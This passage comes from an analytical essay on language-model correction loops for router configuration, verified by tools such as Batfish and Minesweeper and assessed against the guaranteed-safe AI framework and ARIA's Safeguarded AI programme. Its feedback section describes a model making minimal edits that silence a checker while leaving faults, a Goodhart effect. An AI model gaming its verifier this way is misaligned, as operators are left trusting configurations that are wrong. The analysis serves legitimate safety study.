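The most instructive error concerned route reflection. When a router has several routes to the same prefix, it compares them on one attribute after another until one wins. Two of the late tie-breakers are the originator ID, which identifies the router that introduced the route, and the length of the cluster list, which records the reflectors the route has passed through. Lower IDs and shorter lists win. RFC 4456, the standard for route reflection, puts the originator ID before the cluster list length.

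The two orders can select different routes. Take two routes that are equal up to this point:

| | Originator ID | Cluster list length |
|---|---|---|
| Route A | 10.0.0.9 | 1 |
| Route B | 10.0.0.2 | 2 |

Route B wins under the standard's order because its originator ID is lower. The oracle compared the cluster lists first, so it chose route A. If the two routes leave the network through different routers, a verifier that uses the wrong order would predict the wrong exit.

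Both coding agents began with the standard's order, apparently from their general knowledge of the protocol, and switched only after tests showed that the oracle used a different one. The oracle for this feature was Batfish, so the agents learned the new order from Batfish's model of a router. Protogeros and colleagues instead attribute it to FRRouting, citing its source code, and present the switch as an agent learning how real software behaves.

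For OSPF areas and route reflection, passing every test therefore shows agreement with Batfish, which may differ from real routers. Metha had found ten errors in how Batfish handles OSPF and ten in how it handles BGP. If a similar error remained in one of the tested features, the agent would have copied it and still passed the test.

L3VPN provides better evidence because its oracle was FRRouting, running in containers. The agents had to learn that when two sites announce the same prefix, each originating router prefers its own route, even if the rest of the network prefers the other. This preference comes from an attribute that never leaves the router and that the standards don't specify. But FRRouting is only one open-source program, and Cisco's and Juniper's software could behave differently.

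### Equivalent encodings at very different speeds

The tests also don't measure whether a verifier is fast enough to use. Protogeros and colleagues tested each pair of finished verifiers on proving that destinations stay reachable after any single link failure.

| Feature | Routers | Opus 4.8's version | Sonnet 5's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSPF areas | 18 | No answer after 20 minutes | 0.16 seconds |
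| L3VPN over EVPN | 17 | 0.9 seconds | 143 seconds |

For OSPF areas, the difference came from how the formula described paths between areas, which must pass through particular border routers. Sonnet's version read these routers from the configuration and limited the solver to paths through them. Opus's version had the solver check far more paths, most of them impossible.

The researchers then restarted the Opus run with an instruction that the formula also had to scale, and gave the agent a measure of the formula's size without revealing the cause. In two rounds, the agent found the same restriction that Sonnet had used. The proof then took 0.4 seconds, and all 544 tests still passed. The method can therefore improve speed, provided someone measures it. A verifier that takes 20 minutes on 18 routers would be almost useless in a correction loop, however accurate it was.

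### Translation by the model, reasoning by a solver

Hè and Apostolaki built TypoNet, the system of machine-written logical rules described earlier, to support the position that language models in network operations should translate a network's records into logic and leave the reasoning to a solver.

They have three main reasons. A language model's mistakes accumulate over a long chain of reasoning, so one wrong step can ruin a diagnosis. A description of a large network doesn't fit into a prompt. Free-form reasoning is also hard to check, whereas a program can test a rule against recorded behaviour, and a counterexample shows which rule needs repair.

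One of their examples shows the kind of reasoning they want to take away from the model. An operator plans to shut down a port on a core switch. A second switch normally sends both video and control traffic through that port, and has a backup link for video only. The solver applies one rule at a time:

1. The port is down, so the second switch's link to it is down.
2. Video traffic moves to the backup link.
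3. The backup link is already dropping many packets, so video quality suffers.
4. Control traffic has no backup, so its destination becomes unreachable from the second switch.
5. Another switch, which reaches that destination through the second one, loses it too.

The full query used 23 rules across 11 hops. TypoNet answered this and three similar queries correctly in 5 to 34 milliseconds each, without calling a language model. A language model given the same facts in a single prompt answered only the one-hop query.

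A separate experiment gives a better idea of what the solver contributes. The researchers taught TypoNet how faults produce symptoms and gave it as a tool to agents that diagnosed 96 incidents adapted from the NIKA benchmark. They scored each agent by F1, which combines the share of faulty devices that the agent named with the share of named devices that were faulty.

| GPT-5.6 Sol with | F1 |
|---|---|
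| No added rules | 0.672 |
| The rules as plain text | 0.710 |
| The rules and a solver | 0.757 |
| Randomly shuffled rules | 0.55 |

Slightly less than half of the improvement came from the information in the rules, and the rest from having a solver apply them. The test also included 40 healthy networks, which the original NIKA trial appears to have lacked. Without TypoNet, the frontier models reported faults in almost all of these healthy networks. The tool reduced these false alarms by a factor of two to three, but many remained.

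### The evidence for the rules

If the solver does the reasoning, its results depend on whether the rules are right. The language model wrote 121 of the 128 rules in the finished set, and people wrote the other seven. The Detractor, which searches for counterexamples, raised 214 while the rules were being developed. Disabling it cut agreement with held-out behaviour from 97.4% to 41% and left in place plausible rules that never applied to any real state of the network.

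To test the Detractor further, the researchers planted 50 wrong rules by altering correct ones, for instance by reversing their direction. It caught 48. Because the sample is small, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 14%. A language model's mistakes may also be subtler than a reversed rule.

A missed error can spread because the solver applies every rule as written, even a wrong one. If each of 23 rules independently had a 99% chance of being right, the chance that all of them were right would be 0.99^23, or about 79%. Errors can therefore accumulate, as they can in a language model's free-form reasoning. The advantage is that each rule is written down, gives the same result every time, and stays corrected once someone has fixed it.

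Of the 128 rules, 118 also worked unchanged on a second network of 1,191 devices, more than twice the size of the first. However, both networks were emulated, and the rules leave out vendor-specific features. Hè and Apostolaki cite estimates that such features cause over 30% of failures in working networks.

### What finite tests can establish

Critics of machine-written models can object that no finite set of tests proves a model faithful. Both teams accept this. Hè and Apostolaki guarantee that the solver correctly derives what follows from the rules, but they claim only that the evidence has not refuted the rules' match to the network. Protogeros and colleagues point out that a verifier's conclusions cover all environments, while each of their tests checks only one.

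The remaining risk of error can't be calculated from these tests, because an agent chose many of them to attack particular pieces of code. If 600 tests were a random sample of the situations a verifier will meet, passing them all would give 95% confidence that it errs in fewer than about 0.5% of situations. The agent's tests may find more errors than random tests would, but the agent can also stop producing useful new tests long before it has found every error. As a partial remedy, Protogeros and colleagues suggest deliberately altering parts of the verifier. If no test fails after a part is altered, the tests never exercised that part.

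They answer the objection by noting that hand-written verifiers don't come with proofs either. This is fair, and Metha's results support it. Hè and Apostolaki go further, claiming that nobody checks the parsers in tools such as Batfish against a network's own evidence, but the daily comparisons with emulated and live networks contradict that. A hand-written verifier with years of such comparisons may deserve more trust than a new one with 600 tests, but a new one may be the only option for a feature that Batfish lacks.

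A set of rules that was correct when the model wrote it can also become outdated within hours, because operators reconfigure large networks continuously. Verification that uses the outdated rules can then certify a property that the network no longer has.

Using language models to write both the configurations and the verifier adds a risk of shared mistakes. Both coding agents assumed that route reflection followed the published standard, and a model that writes router configurations could easily assume the same. If the verifier contained that assumption, the draft would pass and the loop would not correct it. In the experiment, the correction came from an oracle that neither agent had written.

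## Whether the loop is an instance of guaranteed-safe AI

A correction loop has the same three parts as a guaranteed-safe AI system: a world model, a specification and a verifier. Whether it also provides the guarantee depends mainly on the last check that a draft configuration has to pass. If that check is a proof over all link failures and outside route announcements, the loop comes close to guaranteeing the properties that the proof covers. If the check is one simulation or a few pings, the loop is closer to ordinary testing, which "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" considers inadequate for safety-critical AI.

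### The framework and its grades

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, define a family of approaches with three components:

- The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings.
- The safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier gives a quantitative guarantee that the AI, or its output, meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee can be a proof or an upper bound on the probability of a violation.

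Under the definition, the specification should reflect the risks that society accepts, ideally after collective deliberation. The world model should cover every future effect relevant to the specification and, where feasible, include too many possibilities rather than too few (over-approximation). Over-approximation may cause false alarms, but omitting a possible outcome may hide a fault.

The guarantee does not depend on how developers built the AI or on whether anyone understands its inner workings. But it requires the verifier to approve each output first, so the AI cannot act on the world directly.

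Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked. Each of the three components has its own scale, so a 4 on one scale is not equivalent to a 4 on another.

| Level | World model | Specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Black-box simulator produced by training | Judgements of a pool of people | Improvised tests |
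| 2 | Machine-learned generator of causal models, tested against models that people made | Ordinary language, which a black-box AI interprets | Standard set of tests |
| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Hand-written rules for limited properties that are fairly easy to formalise | Test templates with random contents |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they soundly simplify the laws of physics | Logic in which neural networks represent some human concepts | Fuzzing (software chooses new test inputs according to earlier responses) |
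| 5 | None needed, because the specification covers all possible worlds | Parts that AI writes and people audit | Fuzzing that also examines internal states |
| 6 | | Hand-written rules for comprehensive properties | Sampling that would eventually cover every input |
| 7 | | Everything people might want in every context | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | | | Level 7, with a known limit on what remains uncovered at any time |
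| 9 | | | Sound upper bound on the probability of failure, including a proof that it is zero |
| 10 | | | Level 9, with a proof short enough for people to check |

A strong guarantee needs a verifier at level 8 or above.

### Grading the world model and the specification

In the loop, the world model consists of Batfish's simulation of routers, the topology and the environment. People wrote the simulation and anyone can read its code, which puts it near level 3. It doesn't fully reach that level, which requires experts to audit the whole model, because Batfish's developers instead compare samples of its predictions with real router software.

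Dalrymple and colleagues rate hand-built models of controllable environments, such as those for aircraft controllers, higher, at level 4 or 5. But their definition of level 4 requires a proof that the model is sound, and nobody has proved that Batfish matches even the vendors' software.

The choice of environment matters more than the exact grade. A simulation covers only one environment, so for any property that should survive a link failure, it omits relevant effects and fails the framework's condition on world models. Minesweeper comes much closer to meeting that condition because its formula treats failures and announcements as unknowns. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend the same technique for human behaviour. The world model lists everything a person might do, without predicting what they will do, and the verifier checks every possibility. The technique suits neighbouring networks,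 since people run them and can change their announcements at any time.

Most specifications in the router studies are at level 3. The no-transit policy, for example, is a hand-written rule about one property that is easy to state in logic. Some systems use the level 5 method on a much smaller scale. In Clarify, GPT-4 writes a formal specification for a single clause, and the user reads and approves it. A system that uses a language model to judge whether two configurations mean the same thing is at level 2.

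Almost nothing in these studies corresponds to the condition about society's risks. The operator alone decides what the network must do, even though a route leak can affect other operators and their customers.

### Grading the verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues did not grade network verifiers, so the grades below are an interpretation of their scale.

| Final check | What a pass covers | Approximate level |
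|---|---|---|
| Parser | Whether the text is valid | 0 for behaviour |
| A few pings chosen for the occasion | Those connections in one run | 1 |
| Fixed tests on emulated routers | The tested behaviour in one run | 2 |
| Batfish simulation | Every packet in the query, in one environment | 9 for that environment, 1 or 2 for the network in general |
| Symbolic search of a route map | Every route in the query that the map could receive | 9 for that route map |
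| Lightyear or Minesweeper | The stated property under every failure and announcement | 9 for the network, according to the tool's model |

A guarantee is always relative to a world model, so the Batfish simulation can count as a proof or as a test. Checking every packet is a proof if the model contains only one environment, but the same run tests just a single case if links can fail.

On this scale, the individual route maps in the 2023 no-transit experiment reached level 9, but the network-wide policy did not, because it had only passed a simulation.

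Level 10 would require a proof that people could read, but Dalrymple and colleagues consider level 9 sufficient for formal proofs. Finding a proof may be very hard, but a program of a few hundred lines can check it. An operator using Minesweeper has to trust the solver's report that no counterexample exists, unless the solver also writes out a proof that such a program can check.

The loop must also enforce the verifier's verdict, as Mondal and colleagues' design does. The verdict was only advisory for the repair agent that Asadli and colleagues tested. NetConfArena's agents enter commands into running routers before any independent check, so they would not qualify as guaranteed-safe on a working network.

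A proof about the model also says nothing about how likely the model is to be wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to include this. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a specification proved for those steps holds in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)^n

Suppose ε is 0.1% and each step is one configuration change. After 100 changes, the bound is 0.999^100, or about 90%. No one has published a value of ε for Batfish, so the loop can't yet give such a probability for a real network.

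### What the proposal and ARIA's programme say about networks

Dalrymple and colleagues list information and communication technology among the critical infrastructure that their approach could help protect, but none of their eight worked examples concerns routers. The closest is translating code from one programming language to another, such as from C to Rust. A language model writes the translation, and the specification requires the translated program to behave like the original and to avoid certain security flaws. The Cisco-to-Juniper experiment has almost the same structure, with Campion checking whether the translated configuration is equivalent to the original.

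The largest effort to put the framework into practice is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The programme's founding thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), proposed a "gatekeeper" that would let an AI act only within verified limits. One possible demonstration was in 5G mobile networks, where an AI would aim radio beams and divide frequencies among users. This differs from router configuration because it involves continuously changing physical signals. Dalrymple also planned a proof checker that AI systems could use to test their outputs "and iterate until they are" verifiable, which is in effect a correction loop.

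The original call for applications also gave telecommunication networks as an example, according to the funding page of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. ARIA (2024) wanted these applications to challenge the claim that guaranteed-safe AI would add no economic value beyond mainstream AI's. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reports that nine teams were working in this area by April 2025.

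ARIA then cancelled its £18 million machine-learning project and moved the money to verification tools. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general-purpose models had improved faster than he expected and would probably acquire many of the abilities the programme had meant to develop.

In the same interview, Dalrymple named a formally verified firewall as his leading candidate for a demonstration. It would protect connections between sites such as power stations. These connections once ran over dedicated wires and now cross the internet. This is the closest the programme comes to router configurations, since a firewall filters packets much as an access list does. But a proof about the firewall's code would presumably show only that it applies its rules correctly, even if an operator or a language model wrote the wrong ones.

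In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann puts cybersecurity first and lists telecommunications among the areas to enter as the tools mature. The thesis's possible applications include telecommunications network optimisation and the correctness of distributed protocols, but not router configuration. Ammann also thinks early international agreement on a gatekeeper is less likely than before, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient.

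According to its programme page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* includes eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million in funding. ARIA has dropped a planned second round for cyber-physical applications, although existing projects will run to completion. The programme, which ends in late 2027, provides tools and arguments that may be useful for router configurations, but it has not yet tested the loop directly.

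### Why networks suit the framework

Network configuration has several features that the framework needs and many uses of AI lack. The model's output is a finite text in a restricted language, and the loop can hold that text back until the checks finish. A parser can easily process thousands of lines, which would be a lot for a person to read. If nothing else from the model reaches the routers, the model can affect them only through text that the verifier receives.

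Routers also follow rules that their designers wrote, and researchers can run the same software in a laboratory to test a verifier's predictions. This makes routers a much better starting point than living cells, whose rules researchers have to discover.

The model that writes the drafts doesn't have to be trustworthy if the check is complete. An operator can replace GPT-4 with a newer model and keep the same specification and verifier. Dalrymple and colleagues count this as an economic advantage, because developers can spread the cost of specifications and tools over many AI systems but would have to repeat thorough tests for each one.

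Ammann points to some precedent in HACMS, a US defence research programme in which software with formally verified components withstood sustained attacks by professional testers, including on a manned helicopter. However, HACMS verified software components and did not test whether a language model could write a network's policy.

### Objections and replies

The loop has known faults that count against calling it guaranteed-safe AI. Many checks cover only one environment, specifications omit things the operator wants, and verifiers sometimes model routers incorrectly. Critics of guaranteed-safe AI argue that such problems are much worse outside engineered systems.

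Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules that a verifier could use. Even with such rules, he adds, accurate enough data about the starting conditions would be very hard to obtain. He finds it puzzling that leading advocates have mostly dismissed limits that engineers have known about for decades.

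His objection about rules applies less to routing, because routing does follow symbolic rules, although vendors leave some undocumented. His point about starting conditions still applies to a simulation, because an operator can't know every route that outside networks will announce. Minesweeper doesn't need to know them, because its formula covers every possible announcement. But it can't account for conditions the formula leaves out, such as a hardware fault. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves mention that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware.

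Martinez Suñe, who now works on ARIA's programme, objected to Dickson's claim that advocates expect proofs of a 0% failure rate. The specification can include probabilities of harm, so the aim is a measurable limit on risk. This reply accurately describes the 2024 proposal, but it does little to show that the router loop qualifies as guaranteed-safe AI, because Batfish and Minesweeper report passes and counterexamples without estimating the risk that remains after a pass.

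Dalrymple and colleagues also answer the objection that the world is too complex to model. They argue that any method of making AI safe relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model merely makes them explicit. Networks partly support this reply. An engineer who approves a configuration by reading it also relies on a mental model of the router, and nobody can test that model against 600 cases. However, a pass from a formal tool carries the risk that the engineer may stop looking for errors.

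Zac Hatfield-Dodds's talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* concentrated on biology. He estimated that some proposals would require about a thousand years of progress in microbiology, and noted that the function of much human RNA is unknown. He broadly favours using AI to produce verified software, but he doesn't accept it as a substitute for work on AI safety, partly because systems restricted to verified tasks could not compete with general ones. The router loop is the kind of work he favours, but by the same argument, its success would be little evidence that a general-purpose AI is safe.

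Nora Ammann replied to both critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, defending a more specific use of formal methods than the one they attack. Part of her case concerns AI systems that may be too dangerous for people to interact with directly, because the systems could model and exploit human psychology. A commenter on the post asked how anyone could construct a sound over-approximation of human psychology, or a specification that forbids exploiting it.

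A harsher comment under the same post called the claim that useful sound over-approximations are feasible at all "risible". An over-approximation is useless if it allows so many outcomes that the verifier can't prove anything. For routing, this objection is too strong. Minesweeper allows neighbours to announce anything and still proves properties of networks with hundreds of routers. But it can do so because a route announcement has a fixed set of fields, and nobody has a comparable list of the ways a person might respond to an argument.

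The same critic supports monitoring a system while it runs, but considers it pointless for anyone who believes they have a guarantee. However, the guarantee holds only if the world model is right, and monitoring can reveal that the model is wrong. In a network, software could compare the routes that Batfish predicted with the routers' actual routes after each change. Dalrymple and colleagues propose combining such monitoring with a trusted backup. The previous configuration is an obvious backup if engineers can still reach the router. In Cloudflare's 2022 outage, the faulty change also cut off engineers' direct access.

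### How many accepted drafts are wrong

The quality of the drafts affects safety only when the check is incomplete, and a short calculation shows how much.

Let p be the share of drafts that are wrong and c the share of wrong drafts that the checker catches. Assume that the checker never rejects a correct draft. Out of all drafts, a share 1 − p is correct and passes, and a share p(1 − c) is wrong and passes. The share of accepted drafts that are wrong is therefore

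w = p(1 − c) / ((1 − p) + p(1 − c))

If 750 of 1,000 drafts are wrong, a checker that accepts every correct draft and catches 95% of the wrong ones will accept 250 correct drafts and, on average, 37.5 wrong ones. Wrong drafts then make up 13% of those accepted. If only 100 of the 1,000 drafts are wrong, the checker accepts 900 correct drafts and an average of 5 wrong ones, and the share falls to 0.6%.

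| Assumed share of drafts that are wrong | Checker catches 50% | Checker catches 95% | Checker catches 99% | Checker catches 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 60% | 13% | 2.9% | 0% |
| 10% | 5.3% | 0.6% | 0.1% | 0% |

All of these inputs are assumptions. The 75% is roughly the share of Cornetto's problems that the best model failed to solve completely, but harder or easier tasks would give a different value. The studies of correction loops do not appear to report a value for c. Measuring it would require an independent judge, such as tests on real routers or a review by the operator, because every accepted draft is correct by the standard of the checker that ran the loop.

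The table qualifies the idea that an operator can use any untrusted generator. A pass proves the same thing whether the draft came from a good model or a bad one, but when the checker catches 95% of wrong drafts, a passed draft from the bad model is over 20 times as likely to be wrong. The generator stops mattering only in the last column. False alarms also raise the share of accepted drafts that are wrong. If the checker rejected 20% of the correct drafts in the first example, that share would rise from 13% to about 16%.

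### Retries and feedback

Suppose the software discards each rejected draft and requests a new one without giving a reason. If every draft has the same independent chance of being wrong, another attempt follows with probability pc. The probability that the process eventually accepts a wrong draft is

p(1 − c) × (1 + pc + (pc)² + ...) = p(1 − c) / (1 − pc)

The denominator 1 − pc equals (1 − p) + p(1 − c), so this is the same w as before. A limit on the number of attempts doesn't change the share either, because extra attempts increase correct and wrong acceptances by the same factor.

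Repeated attempts increase the number of wrong configurations in use. With p at 75% and c at 95%, one attempt at each of 1,000 tasks produces about 250 correct acceptances and 38 wrong ones. Allowing up to five attempts at each task produces about 710 correct acceptances and 106 wrong ones. An operator who looks only at the pass rate would see it rise from 29% to 82% but would not see the additional faults.

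Retries also raise the share of accepted drafts that are wrong if tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose half the tasks have a 10% chance of a wrong draft and the other half have a 90% chance, and the checker catches 95% of wrong drafts and accepts all correct ones. After one attempt, 4.8% of accepted drafts are wrong. If the software retries until every task passes, about 16% are wrong, because the later acceptances come mostly from the hard tasks.

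Feedback breaks the assumption of independence and can make accepted drafts more or less reliable. A good error report helps the model correct the real fault, which lowers p. But the model may instead make the smallest change that removes the error message, leaving wrong drafts that are harder for the same checker to catch. Suppose feedback reduces p from 75% to 50% but also reduces c from 95% to 80%. More drafts are correct, but the share of accepted drafts that are wrong rises from 13% to 17%. If c had stayed at 95%, that share would have fallen to about 5%.

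GPT-4's faulty no-transit filter shows how this could happen. A checker that tested only routes from R3 would have accepted a narrow repair that blocked those routes but leaked routes from R4, R5 and R6. A symbolic search for each of the four labels would have rejected that repair.

The loop keeps whatever passes, so this effect can arise without deception. Training a model on the checker's verdicts would probably strengthen the effect. Dalrymple and colleagues describe the same problem as Goodhart's law, warning that a measure that tracks safety well in normal use can stop doing so once a system optimises for it.

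Dalrymple argued in the 2025 interview with ARIA that feedback from a proof checker is much harder to exploit than feedback from tests, since the AI has to prove its output correct in all cases. This is a good reason to prefer symbolic checks in the loop, but they don't protect against a gap in the specification, such as a missing requirement that customers stay connected. As Ammann writes, when AI does more of the proving, trust concentrates in the specifications and the assumptions around them.

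### What would not carry over to other domains

The router loop checks a document before anyone uses it. In many proposed uses of AI, such as controlling a power grid, the AI acts continuously, so there is no finished document to check. The verifier must then establish how the AI will respond to every situation it may meet, and Ammann acknowledges that direct proofs about neural networks in such roles may be infeasible.

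Network properties are unusually easy to define, because a packet either reaches a prefix or does not. Dalrymple and colleagues contrast such cases with a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice causes harm depends on many facts about the person and the world, and people disagree about what counts as harm in borderline cases. A verifier can't return a useful counterexample until someone has defined the property it checks.

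Systems in other fields are also much harder to copy in a laboratory. Researchers can restart an emulated router with one condition changed, but they can't do this with a patient or an economy, so errors in a medical or economic world model may go undetected for years.

Finally, a router applies its configuration regardless of any explanation that came with it. But a person who reads a language model's advice reacts to its wording, confidence and omissions, so the world model would have to include all three. The router loop has a smaller version of this problem when a model explains its draft to the engineer who approves it, because Batfish checks the configuration but not the explanation.
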